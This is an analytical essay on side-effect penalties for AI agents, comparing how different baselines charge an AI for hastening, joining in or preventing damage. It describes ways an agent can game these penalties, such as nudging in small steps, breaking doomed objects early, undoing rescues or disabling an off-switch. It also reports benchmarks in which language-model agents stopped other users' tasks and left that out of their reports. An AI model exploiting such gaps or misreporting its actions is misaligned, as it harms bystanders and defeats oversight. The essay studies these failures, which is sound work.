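For $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives a penalty of 0.01 when the vandal is one step away, 0.096 at ten steps and 0.63 at a hundred. As $n$ grows, the penalty approaches 1, the same as for breaking a vase that would have lasted forever. The penalty for speeding up damage therefore falls between the penalties for joining in damage and adding it, in proportion to the discounted time that the vase has lost.

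These small penalties can change what the AI does. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and the AI would gain a reward of 1 from breaking the vase. If nobody threatens the vase, the penalty is 10 and the AI leaves it alone. If a vandal will break it in ten steps, the penalty is 0.96 and the AI breaks it first. If the vandal is eleven steps away, the penalty is 1.05, so the AI does better to wait one step before breaking it.

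### The same charge in instalments

Under the initial inaction baseline, the AI pays for an early blow in instalments: 1 at each of the $n$ steps for which the vase would have survived, and nothing once the vandal's moment has passed. The discounted total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

The initial-state baseline gives the same figure as the difference between two totals. An AI that breaks the vase now receives a penalty of 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. An AI that stands by receives the same penalty at every step once the vandal breaks it $n$ steps later, for a total of $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 10$, the totals are 100 and 90.4, so the extra penalty for breaking the vase sooner is 9.6.

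Both results are the discounted-rollout charge divided by the constant $1-\gamma$.

| Baseline and comparison | Charge for a lead time of $n$ | $n=1$ | $n=10$ | $n=100$ | Never threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise, compared 10 steps ahead | 0 if $n \leq 10$, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise, discounted rollouts | $1-\gamma^n$ | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1 |
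| Initial inaction, discounted total | $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$ | 1 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| Initial state, discounted extra charge | $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$ | 1 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |

The blog post *(In)action rollouts* considers a stricter penalty that takes the absolute difference at each future step and then adds these up, instead of adding up first and then taking the absolute value. The post notes that this looks like a penalty with an inaction baseline that starts at the present step instead of at the beginning. If the AI breaks the vase early, the order makes no difference, because the vase is never better off than in the baseline, and both versions give $1-\gamma^n$.

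The per-step penalties stop when the episode ends, which is after 20 steps in the vase world of Krakovna and colleagues. If an AI broke a vase in the first step under the initial inaction baseline, it would receive at most 20 penalties, totalling 18.2 after discounting. The total would be the same whether a vandal was due to break the vase in 20 steps or never, because the episode would end first.

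A later design by Krakovna and colleagues, from 2020, treats the end of the episode differently. It rewards the AI for future tasks that both it and a do-nothing reference agent could still complete. Each ordinary step has a weight of $1-\gamma$, and the final step has a weight of 1. If the episode lasts until step $n$, when the vandal would have broken the vase, the AI's lost reward after discounting adds up to $1-\gamma^n$, the same as with discounted rollouts. If the episode ends sooner, at step $T < n$, the loss is $(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T = 1$, because the comparison stops while the reference vase is still whole and the final weight stands for all the time that follows. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a vandal due in ten steps, the AI loses 1 for breaking the vase if the episode ends at step 9, but only 0.096 if it ends at step 10.

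### Could the AI have saved the vase?

So far the penalty has depended on whether the vase is whole. Attainable utility instead measures what the AI could still achieve, which can give a very different result when a hammer is heading for the vase.

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to keep the first vase whole, with a reward of $1-\gamma$ for each step it stays whole. A vase that lasts forever is then worth 1. Once the AI has broken the vase, the attainable value is 0. If the AI takes a noop instead and could still stop the vandal at the next step, it could keep the vase forever, so the attainable value is 1. If it could no longer stop the vandal, the vase would last at most the $n$ remaining steps, worth $1-\gamma^n$.

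The one-step penalty is the difference between breaking the vase and taking the noop. (The $Q$ values of Turner and colleagues start one step earlier, which multiplies each figure by $\gamma$.) An AI that could have stopped the vandal therefore receives the full penalty of 1, as if nobody had threatened the vase. It receives the lower penalty only if rescue was impossible. If a rescue attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt leaves the vandal on schedule, the penalty is $1-(1-p)\gamma^n$. With $p = 0.5$ and the vandal ten steps away, that is 0.55.

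Two robots that strike the same blow can thus get very different penalties. A robot strong enough to hold the vandal back gets a penalty of 1, while one too weak to do so gets 0.096. The penalty counts the lost opportunity for a rescue, even if the robot would never have attempted one.

Inaction rollouts weaken this effect because they extend the baseline past the point where the AI could have stepped in. If the AI could stop the vandal until the last moment, the attainable value is 1 at each of the first $n$ steps of the baseline rollout and 0 afterwards. The discounted average is $1-\gamma^n$, so the penalty for an AI able to prevent the harm falls from 1 to 0.096 when $n = 10$.

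If the AI could never stop him, the charge falls further still. At step $k$ of the baseline rollout the vase has $n-k$ steps left, and its attainable value is $1-\gamma^{n-k}$. The weighted average is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\left(1-\gamma^{n-k}\right) = 1-\gamma^n - n(1-\gamma)\gamma^n$$

which is only 0.005 for ten steps. The formula allows for the coming blow twice, first in the attainable value, which is already a forecast, and again in the rollout that averages those forecasts.

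| Attainable utility, $\gamma = 0.99$ | $n=1$ | $n=10$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, rescue possible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One step, rescue impossible | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 |
| Discounted rollouts, rescue possible until the blow | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 |
| Discounted rollouts, rescue never possible | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.27 |

Turner and colleagues added rollouts because the one-step comparison penalized an AI far too little for disabling its off-switch. But rollouts also reduce the penalty for speeding up damage that the AI could have prevented, so a designer who chooses between the two forms is choosing between these errors. Turner and colleagues' model-free agents, which learn without a forecast of the world, use the one-step form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also uses it, but averages only the losses. If its learned values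 reflect the best the agent could do, an agent that could have stopped the damage would receive the full penalty for bringing it forward.

The distinction is less sharp under relative reachability, because a state counts as reachable if the AI can get there even once. If the AI breaks the vase, it can no longer reach states in which the vase is whole and the vandal is on his way, even if it could never have stopped him. If it could have stopped him, it also can no longer reach states in which the vase is whole after his visit.

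### A conveyor belt at double speed

An AI can make harm happen sooner without doing the damage itself. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end at step 20 and break. The AI pushes a lever that permanently doubles the belt's speed, and the vase falls at step 10 instead.

Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize this, just as it doesn't penalize putting a vase on a belt. (A measure that also tracked the vase's position would register a small difference.) When the vandal is ten steps away, the hammer blow also brings the breakage forward by ten steps, but this baseline gives it a penalty of 1.

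A single comparison $k$ steps ahead gives a charge of 1 if $k$ is between 10 and 19. Otherwise the charge is 0, because the vase has fallen in neither world when $k$ is below 10 and in both when $k$ is 20 or more.

Discounted rollouts count the ten lost steps at the point in the future where they occur. If the AI moves a breakage from step $n$ to step $m$, the charge is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=m}^{n-1}\gamma^k = \gamma^m-\gamma^n$$

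The hammer blow is the case $m = 0$. For the belt, $0.99^{10} - 0.99^{20}$ is 0.086, slightly less than the 0.096 for a hammer blow ten steps early, because the lost steps come later and are discounted more. The initial inaction baseline charges 1 at each step from 10 to 19, which comes to 8.6 after discounting. The extra charge under the initial-state baseline is the same.

The charge for doubling the belt's speed grows with the belt's length only up to a point. If the vase would have fallen at step $n$, it now falls at step $n/2$, and the charge is $x - x^2$ with $x = \gamma^{n/2}$, which is never above a quarter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the charge peaks when the fall is about 138 steps away. For a fall 1,000 steps away, the charge is only 0.007, even though the vase falls 500 steps sooner, because the discount factor gives little weight to steps that far ahead.

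The AI's ability to prevent the harm raised the charge to 1 in the hammer case, but here it can lower the charge. If the AI could still lift the vase off the faster belt, the one-step attainable-utility charge is 0, because the AI can still save the vase with or without the push. If the push makes the belt too fast for the AI to catch a vase it could have caught before, the attainable value drops from 1 to the value of ten remaining steps, and the charge is 0.90.

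### Many small pushes

If an AI is penalized for one large push, it might try to get the same result with small ones. Suppose the belt keeps its normal speed, but the AI nudges it forward one extra square at each of the first ten steps. Each nudge makes the vase fall one step earlier, so after ten nudges it falls at step 10, as it did when the AI doubled the belt's speed.

| Baseline and comparison | One push that doubles the speed | Ten nudges |
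|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, compared 9 steps ahead | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, compared 10 steps ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise, always compared at step 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise, discounted rollouts | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Initial inaction, discounted total | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Initial state, discounted extra charge | 8.6 | 8.6 |

(The single-comparison figures leave out the slight discount on a charge that falls after the first step.)

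The results for comparisons nine and ten steps ahead differ only because of how the steps happen to line up. Each nudge moves the comparison one step later and the vase's fall one step earlier, so the gap between them shrinks by two steps. With a ten-step lookahead, the AI's fifth nudge is assessed at step 14, when the vase is whole with or without that nudge. The sixth is assessed at step 15, when the vase has fallen either way. Each nudge changes the vase's state at only one step, and the comparison misses that step both times, so neither nudge is penalized. With a nine-step lookahead, the sixth nudge is assessed at step 14, exactly when it makes the vase fall, and the AI receives a penalty of 1.

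Using a fixed date for the comparison closes this gap. If every comparison is at step 15, some nudge must move the fall from step 16 to step 15, and the AI is penalized 1 for that nudge. The planning agents of Turner and colleagues used a fixed date, time step 9. The AI is still not penalized for bringing forward damage that was already due by the fixed date. It can't escape the penalty for hastening later damage by waiting, because the date doesn't move.

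With discounted rollouts the nudges save nothing, for a more general reason. Number the AI's actions so that action $t$ produces state $t$, and let $c_t$ be the charge for action $t$ with gains counted as negative. Then

$$\sum_{t \geq 0}\gamma^t c_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \geq 0}\gamma^t\,(v'_t - v_t)$$

where $v'_t$ is the vase's value in the history where the AI never acts. The right-hand side is $1-\gamma$ times the discounted total under the initial inaction baseline, and it depends only on when the vase breaks. The identity holds because each action is compared with a noop from the state that the previous action left behind. The forecast made after one action therefore cancels against the baseline forecast for the next, and only the first forecast and the actual history remain.

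This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves by the same cancellation and traces to Kakade and Langford in 2002. The lemma expresses the difference in value between two policies as a discounted sum of the advantages of one policy's actions, measured against what the other policy would have obtained from the same states. Here the other policy takes noops forever.

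Actual penalties don't count gains as negative. This doesn't affect the total when every nudge goes the same way, but it does when the AI moves the belt back and forth. If the AI's task requires it to jog the belt forward one square and then back, five times in the first ten steps, the vase still falls at step 20, and the initial inaction baseline gives a total of 0. With discounted rollouts and truncated differences, each forward jog adds 0.008 and the backward jogs subtract nothing, for a total of 0.041. With absolute differences, the backward jogs add as much as the forward ones, and the total is 0.083, almost as much as the penalty for making the vase fall ten steps early.

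A comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* calls the general difficulty the "winding road" problem. A driver who keeps steering to stay on the road can incur a new penalty for every turn under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, but the initial inaction baseline would not penalise those turns.

One-step attainable utility can also fail to penalize small nudges. A nudge that leaves the AI time to lift the vase off the belt destroys no opportunity, so it incurs no penalty. The AI can nudge the vase almost to the edge and then take noops while it falls. Noops incur no penalty either, so the AI is not penalized at any step.

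### Discount rates and rollout lengths

The discount factors in published experiments look similar but lead to different penalties. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for their exact agents and 0.95 for those that used a neural network, while Turner and colleagues used 0.996 by default. If the rollouts used these factors, the penalty for breaking a vase ten steps early would be 0.096 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.40 at 0.95 and 0.039 at 0.996. The AI would receive half the full penalty for a vase if it broke the vase about 69, 14 or 173 steps early, respectively.

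As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the charge under discounted rollouts approaches 1 for every lead time, the same charge as without rollouts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the charge approaches 0 for any finite lead time, so with $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the AI could destroy something a million steps early with almost no penalty.

A designer cannot avoid this by choosing $\gamma$ well, because the same factor also sets the penalty for delayed damage. If the AI causes a breakage that happens $n$ steps later and would not otherwise have happened, the penalty is $\gamma^n$. If it brings an inevitable breakage forward by $n$ steps to the present, the penalty is $1-\gamma^n$. The two always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a hundred steps, they are 0.37 and 0.63. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases the penalty for the delayed breakage to 0.90 but reduces the penalty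 for the early one to 0.10.

Lead time is also measured in steps, so the charge depends on how long the designer makes each step. Suppose the vandal is ten seconds away. With one-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the charge for striking now is 0.096. If the designer switches to steps of a tenth of a second and leaves $\gamma$ alone, the lead time becomes 100 steps and the charge for the same strike rises to 0.63.

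Raising $\gamma$ to the power of the step length, here $0.99^{0.1}$, restores the penalty to 0.096. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies this correction even to the algorithm it uses for comparison, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness". The initial inaction baseline needs a further correction. Shorter steps mean ten times as many penalties, so with the corrected $\gamma$ the total rises from 9.6 to 95 unless the designer also multiplies each penalty by 0.1. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier work had recommended both adjustments, to the discount factor and to the rewards.

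Rollout length matters even with discounting, because a program can simulate only a limited number of steps. If the rollouts stop after $K$ steps, the charge is $1-\gamma^n$ for a lead time $n$ of up to $K$ steps and $1-\gamma^K$ for any longer lead time. With $K = 10$, the charge for breaking a vase that nobody threatens is 0.096, the same as for breaking one that had ten steps left. A larger $\beta$ raises both charges but leaves them equal.

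Turner and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to rollout length, as long as the rollouts were long enough for the relevant interaction to happen. That finding does not carry over to an early blow. A crate that the agent pushes into a corner stays there, so every later comparison shows the same difference. An early blow makes a difference only until the vandal would have struck, so a single comparison gives 1 before that moment and 0 after it.

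Even a small programming error could make the penalty almost independent of how much sooner the damage happens. The printed recursion for rollout values has a stray factor of $1-\gamma$, which makes each successive step's weight about a hundredth of the one before when $\gamma = 0.99$. A program that followed it would give a penalty of 0.0100 for breaking a vase one step early and 0.0101 for breaking one that would have lasted for ever.

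## Is the AI charged for standing by, and does it gain by stepping in?

Suppose the vandal is ten steps away and the AI has not touched anything. It can take the noop and watch, or hold him back. Under both inaction baselines, watching incurs no penalty, because they compare the AI's behaviour with doing nothing.

The initial-state baseline is the exception. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an AI that watches the vandal break the vase receives the total discounted penalty of 90.4 calculated earlier. If the AI permanently stops the vandal, the room never changes and the total is 0, so stopping him changes the penalty by −90.4. With $\beta = 1$, the AI would give up a task reward of 90 to stop him, even though nobody asked it to protect vases.

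The calculation doesn't depend on whether the change is bad. If the vandal were a hungry customer and the vase were his dinner, the AI would gain the same 90.4 by taking the food away. An AI with this baseline has the same kind of reason to keep a candle from burning down as it has to keep a house from burning down.

### Interference with sushi and pallets

Krakovna and colleagues built their sushi restaurant to test for this incentive. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can take the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's square, and reaching the goal takes the same number of steps either way.

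The researchers trained the agents with tabular Q-learning, which stores a learned value for every combination of state and action. Each agent explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then not at all for the last 1,000. The researchers chose $\beta$ by average performance over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled them so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for taking the dish away.

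An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the dish alone. Relative reachability and attainable utility both lowered the score to 0 when used with the initial-state baseline. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1 under every penalty.

The score of 0 is for the best of the eight values of $\beta$, so none of the weights tested removed the incentive. The score does not measure how strong the incentive was, because interfering required no extra steps and even a very small gain would have been enough to determine the agent's route.

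In DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the code for these worlds, the vase world and the original sushi world use the same map and belt, and in both the object changes irreversibly at the end of the belt. Apart from the task reward, the harmful process differs from the harmless one only in a score hidden from the AI: −50 when a vase reaches the end and +50 when a dish of sushi does. A penalty that depends only on states is the same in both worlds, so it cannot encourage the AI to save the vase without also encouraging it to take the sushi.

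Turner and colleagues tested the same incentive in a world they call Interference, where a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent stops the pallet if it touches it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the hidden score subtracts 2 if the agent stops the pallet. Most of their agents had a perfect model of the world and chose the best nine-step plan. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one with the initial-state baseline stopped the pallet.

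The README for the *Attainable Utility Preservation* code describes similar behaviour in a sushi variant. It warns that this world has more states, so the auxiliary values need more than the default 4,000 training episodes to converge. Until they do, the initial-state agent does not interfere. An undertrained agent could therefore pass the test even though its penalty rewards interference.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested agents in larger worlds, using SafeLife, a game in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. One agent was penalised for every cell that differed from its initial value. It kept its side effects low in three tasks without random change. In the fourth task, spawners kept creating new cells at random, and the agent usually wandered about without earning any reward.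 In that same task, an attainable-utility agent, which compares each action with doing nothing, earned 111% of the reward of an unpenalised agent and caused 39% as many side effects.

All these tests count leaving the process alone as the right answer, which is reasonable for sushi. But if the pallet were about to crush the person, an inaction baseline would still give the AI no reason to stop it, because a noop would incur no penalty.

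### What a rescue costs

Under an inaction baseline, the AI gets no penalty for standing by, but it may get one for stepping in. Step 0 is the moment just after the AI has locked the vandal out. The vase now lasts permanently in the actual world but breaks at step $n$ in the do-nothing world. The two worlds are the same before step $n$, and from then on the actual world has a vase that the baseline lacks.

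Truncated differences ignore gains, so the charge for the rescue is zero. Absolute differences count the surviving vase as a deviation. With discounted rollouts, the charge is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=n}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \gamma^n$$

For $n = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 0.90 for saving the vase and $1-\gamma^n$, or 0.10, for breaking it immediately. The two penalties add up to 1 because at every future step exactly one of the two acts leaves the vase in a different state from the baseline.

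| Baseline ($n = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$) | Differences | Stand by | Save the vase | Break it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state, discounted total | Either | 90.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Initial inaction, discounted total | Truncated | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Initial inaction, discounted total | Absolute | 0 | 90.4 | 9.6 |
| Stepwise, discounted rollouts | Truncated | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Stepwise, discounted rollouts | Absolute | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

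A penalty based on absolute differences is largest for the most urgent rescues. When the vandal is one step away, the penalty is 0.99 for saving the vase and 0.01 for breaking it. The two penalties are about equal at 69 steps. At 100 steps, the penalty is 0.37 for saving the vase and 0.63 for breaking it.

This can change what the AI does with the vase. Suppose the vase is on a shelf, the AI gets a reward of 5 for clearing the shelf right away, and $\beta = 10$. If there is no vandal, the penalty is 0 for carrying the vase to safety and 10 for smashing it, so the AI carries it to safety. If a vandal would break the vase in ten steps, the penalty is 9.0 for carrying it to safety and 0.96 for smashing it, so the AI smashes it, for a net reward of about 4.

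The penalty differs under other forms of the stepwise comparison. Without rollouts, an early rescue incurs no penalty even under absolute differences, because one step later the vase is whole in both worlds. The AI is penalized 1 only if it catches the hammer at the last moment. If the designer compares the worlds at a single step $k$, the penalty for the rescue is 1 if the vandal would have struck by then and 0 otherwise.

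Attainable utility measures what the AI could still do, so the penalty for a rescue can depend on when the AI acts. In the one-step form, with the same goal of keeping the vase whole, an AI with time to spare gets no penalty for a rescue. It could have taken a noop and still saved the vase at the next step, so acting now gives it no new ability. If this is its last chance, a noop would leave the vase whole for only $n$ more steps, and the penalty for the rescue is $\gamma^n$. An AI that waits until the last moment may therefore be penalized for a rescue that would have carried no penalty earlier. With discounted rollouts, even the early rescue is penalized by $\gamma^n$, because the baseline continues past the point where the AI could have acted.

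### Offsetting after a rescue

Under the initial inaction baseline with absolute differences, an AI that rescues the vase has a reason to undo the rescue later (offsetting), because the penalty starts at the step when the vase would have broken and lasts until the vase does break.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in their vase world, where a vase moves along a belt and breaks at the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it off. An offsetting agent takes it off, collects the reward, then walks round to the other side and pushes it back on. The researchers trained and scored the agents as before, except that a score of 0 now meant the vase had broken.

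The agent without a penalty scored 0.98. Every penalty did well with the stepwise baseline and with the initial-state baseline, under which an intact vase is not a deviation. With the initial inaction baseline, every penalty that used absolute differences led to offsetting.

Truncated differences did not always prevent offsetting. They did when there was no discounting, because the agent could still put the vase back and so had not lost access to any state. But relative reachability with discounting scored 0 even with truncated differences. After a rescue, the states with a broken vase take longer to reach than they do in the baseline, and a discounted measure counts that delay as a loss. Truncation therefore makes the penalty for a rescue exactly zero only if the measure ignores how long states take to reach. Attainable utility with truncated differences avoided offsetting some of the time,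 and the researchers thought this inconsistency was probably a convergence problem.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt, because it penalizes the rescue only once and penalizes returning the vase as a separate act.

Turner and colleagues ran their own version of this world, called Offset. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving down twice, which saves the vase, and the hidden score drops by 2 if the agent then puts the vase back. The table gives their results for Offset, Interference and a third world, Correction, in which the agent should not disable its off-switch. "AUP" stands for attainable utility preservation, their name for the method.

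| Agent | Baseline | Differences | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise | Absolute | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Decrease AUP | Stepwise | Truncated | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Stepwise, no rollouts | Absolute | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction AUP | Initial inaction | Absolute | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state AUP | Initial state | Absolute | Fail | Pass | Fail |
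| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | Truncated | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard (no penalty) | None | None | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passes both Offset and Interference, so a failure in either world comes from the penalty. The full AUP agent passes Offset even though it uses absolute differences, so its reward for the rescue was larger than the penalty. Neither research team tested a worthwhile rescue that earned no reward, where a penalty of 0.90 would matter most.

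In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) argued that offsetting is not always bad. An AI that opens the front door to go to the store should close it behind it, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. She proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The AI would get a reward of 1 for every step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt.

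This works only if the reward is large enough. If the AI gets a reward of 1 per step for a whole vase and a penalty of $\beta$ per step for the deviation, it keeps the vase only when $\beta$ is below 1. Krakovna's second suggestion avoids this condition by restarting the do-nothing history from the current state each time the AI earns a task reward, so the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline. She notes that this assumes occasional rewards for real achievements, with no small rewards for progress along the way.

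### Why not ignore gains altogether?

Truncated differences would leave most rescues unpenalized, but they also don't penalize an AI for resisting shutdown. That is the main reason to use absolute differences instead.

Experiments support this. In the Correction world, agents penalized with relative reachability or the truncated version of AUP disabled the off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the initial inaction baseline. Their agents, penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility, disabled the switch only when the penalty excluded gains. They have no results for the stepwise baseline in that world because they assumed a deterministic environment when computing rollouts.

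A designer who keeps absolute differences can partly rely on the penalties differing in size. Shutdown affects almost every goal an AI might have, while a vase matters only to goals about the vase. With a suitable $\beta$, a modest reward could outweigh the penalty for saving a vase but fall far short of the penalty for resisting shutdown. This helps only if someone rewards the rescue, and it becomes less reliable as the stakes of the rescue rise, because saving a town from a flood would affect many goals too.

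*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, replacing the fixed weight on the penalty with one that the system adjusts as it runs, to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur. In the vase example, a different weight would raise or lower the penalty for a rescue, but could not turn it into a gain.

### Steering a car that would otherwise crash

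In the winding-road problem from the comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the driver prevents a crash at every bend by steering, so the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize each turn of the wheel.

Suppose the road bends every 50 steps and the AI always turns two steps before the car would crash. If the AI turns and then does nothing, the car crashes at the next bend, at step 52. If it doesn't turn, the car crashes at step 2. With absolute differences and $\gamma = 0.99$, each turn costs

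$$\gamma^2-\gamma^{52} = 0.39$$

for every separate thing that the crash would destroy. Ten bends cost 3.9 before discounting. Each passenger adds the same amount again if the measure counts passengers, so the AI pays more to keep a full car on the road than an empty one. Letting go of the wheel costs nothing. With truncated differences, steering is free, because a later crash is only a gain.

The repeated charges are less severe than they look if the AI discounts its future penalties with the same $\gamma$. Over an endless road, they add up to

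$$\frac{\gamma^2-\gamma^{52}}{1-\gamma^{50}} = \gamma^2$$

or 0.98, which is what the AI would pay for a single rescue that made the car safe for good. Each turn postpones the crash, and the AI pays only for the time it gains. The charges become much larger in total if the AI adds them up without discounting.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the AI gets no penalty for the turns if the car would have stayed parked without the AI, because the car is then intact both in the baseline and in reality. If the AI took over a car that was already moving, the car in the baseline crashes at the first bend. A penalty that uses absolute differences then adds 1 per step for each thing the crash would have destroyed, until the journey ends.

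### Do any tests let the AI join in or speed up?

The sushi, vase and pallet worlds test whether an AI stops a process or undoes a rescue, but they don't show what it does when it could take part in the damage. In DeepMind's code for the belt, the vase breaks only if it reaches the end, so the agent can't break it by hitting it. The agent also can't speed the vase up after putting it back, because the belt moves one square per action and, according to a comment in the code, the vase then stays to the right of the agent until it falls. In Turner and colleagues' Offset world, the only side effect that lowers the hidden score is putting a rescued vase back.

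Later versions and benchmarks do not fill the gap. MASA's *Safety Gridworlds*, a software library that includes a version of the belt world, has four movement actions and no noop, so the agent cannot simply stand by.

SafeLife is richer, but its side-effect score would miss damage that only hastens a loss. Turner and colleagues compare the green cells at the end of an episode with those that natural development would have left. If an agent destroyed a pattern that would have died before the end anyway, the two final grids could be identical and the score would be zero. The score applies an inaction baseline at a single date, so it shares that baseline's failure to detect that the loss came early.

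Tests from 2026 have moved to language-model agents that use real software. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 cases in which an agent needs a resource that another task is already using, such as memory on a graphics processor or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the other task failed. In 31.9% of those runs, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. Telling the agents to avoid affecting existing tasks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

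These agents did stop processes they had not started, but they did so to get the resource, not to lower a penalty. Xie and colleagues checked that each stopped task had been running properly before the agent began, so nothing else was about to cause the damage, and it counts as harm the agent added.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead counts changes that the user did not authorise, which doesn't require a baseline. Across 201 office tasks and 11 models, such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This test could count an unauthorised deletion even if a scheduled job was about to delete the same file, but the reported rates do not separate out such cases.

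*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that could grant favours to other teams. Some of these favours harmed an absent team, and the penalty applied to those. It cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted overall also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Here too, the harm tested follows from the agent's own favour. None of these experiments tested whether a trained agent would join in or speed up damage, as the arithmetic predicts.

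### Can an AI kill by not acting?

In a comment on Vika's 2020 post, adamShimi objected to letting an AI stand by without penalty. He wrote that in some examples the baseline is what should happen, while in others it is something that should not happen, such as a car killing a pedestrian. He asked whether an impact measure should first evaluate the baseline, so that the AI is penalized only for departing from a good one.

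Krakovna replied that a baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen would usually require someone to supply information about each environment, and impact measures are meant to avoid the need for that.

adamShimi answered that killing someone by not acting still feels different from not killing someone by not acting. Krakovna agreed that impact measures do not draw this distinction. She compared the do-nothing baseline to a world in which nobody ever deployed the AI. If someone dies in that world, the death is not the AI's responsibility and not part of its impact. She suspected that the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would remain if he described the case as someone dying while the AI does nothing.

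Her comparison holds for an AI that arrives in a room where a vandal is already at work, but it holds less well for an AI that has taken over someone's job. Suppose a town replaces its lifeguard with a robot, and the robot takes the noop when a swimmer gets into trouble. The swimmer drowns in the actual world and in both inaction baselines, so the robot gets no penalty. If nobody had deployed the robot, the lifeguard would have been on the beach and might have saved the swimmer. A baseline in which the AI was never switched on, like the one Armstrong and Levinstein used, could therefore penalize the robot for standing by, regardless of how anyone uses the word "killing".

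adamShimi then suggested comparing both outcomes, the one after acting and the one after a noop, with the present state. A death would then count as a large change even if it happened by default. Turner, who had joined the discussion, said he liked this baseline but saw a serious problem. The AI is switched on at present, so allowing a shutdown would count as a large change, and the AI would have a strong reason to prevent it. The sushi problem would return as well. The dish is uneaten at present, so the AI could lower its penalty by keeping it that way.

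Turner also suggested training a simpler policy and using it in place of the noop, so that the baseline would reflect what normally happens. A simple driving policy would keep the car on the road, so an AI that let go of the wheel would be penalized for the crash. In the vandal case, the penalty would depend on whether the simple policy had learned to stop him.

### Doing and allowing

Moral philosophers often distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Many hold that pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull them out, though most would still blame a person who could easily have helped. A penalty that compares each action with a noop builds in a version of this distinction. It treats whatever happens after a noop as allowed and doesn't penalize it, even if the AI could have prevented it with no effort.

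The line falls in a different place from the philosophers' line, however. The AI gets no penalty for the act of striking a vase together with the vandal, because its blow changes nothing, but under absolute differences it gets a penalty of 0.90 for preventing harm by holding the vandal back. The penalty measures how much difference an action makes, and a noop makes none by definition.

The penalty also depends on which behaviour the designer treats as the noop. If a robot holding a vase above a stone floor goes limp when switched off, dropping the vase is the noop. The robot then incurs no penalty for letting go, and under absolute differences it is penalised for holding on. If its joints lock when switched off, holding on is the noop, and opening its hand incurs the full penalty for a broken vase. The design of the joints therefore determines whether letting go counts as breaking the vase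 or merely allowing it to fall.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* lets the parties specify in their contract what counts as doing nothing (the no-op). A hospital could specify that a software agent's no-op is to keep renewing the order for blood supplies. Failing to renew it would then count as a side effect.

Even a true noop may affect the surroundings. In SafeLife, no cell can come to life or die in the eight squares around the agent, so an agent that stands still next to a changing pattern freezes part of it. A stepwise penalty does not count this effect, because the agent stands in the same place in both of the outcomes being compared.

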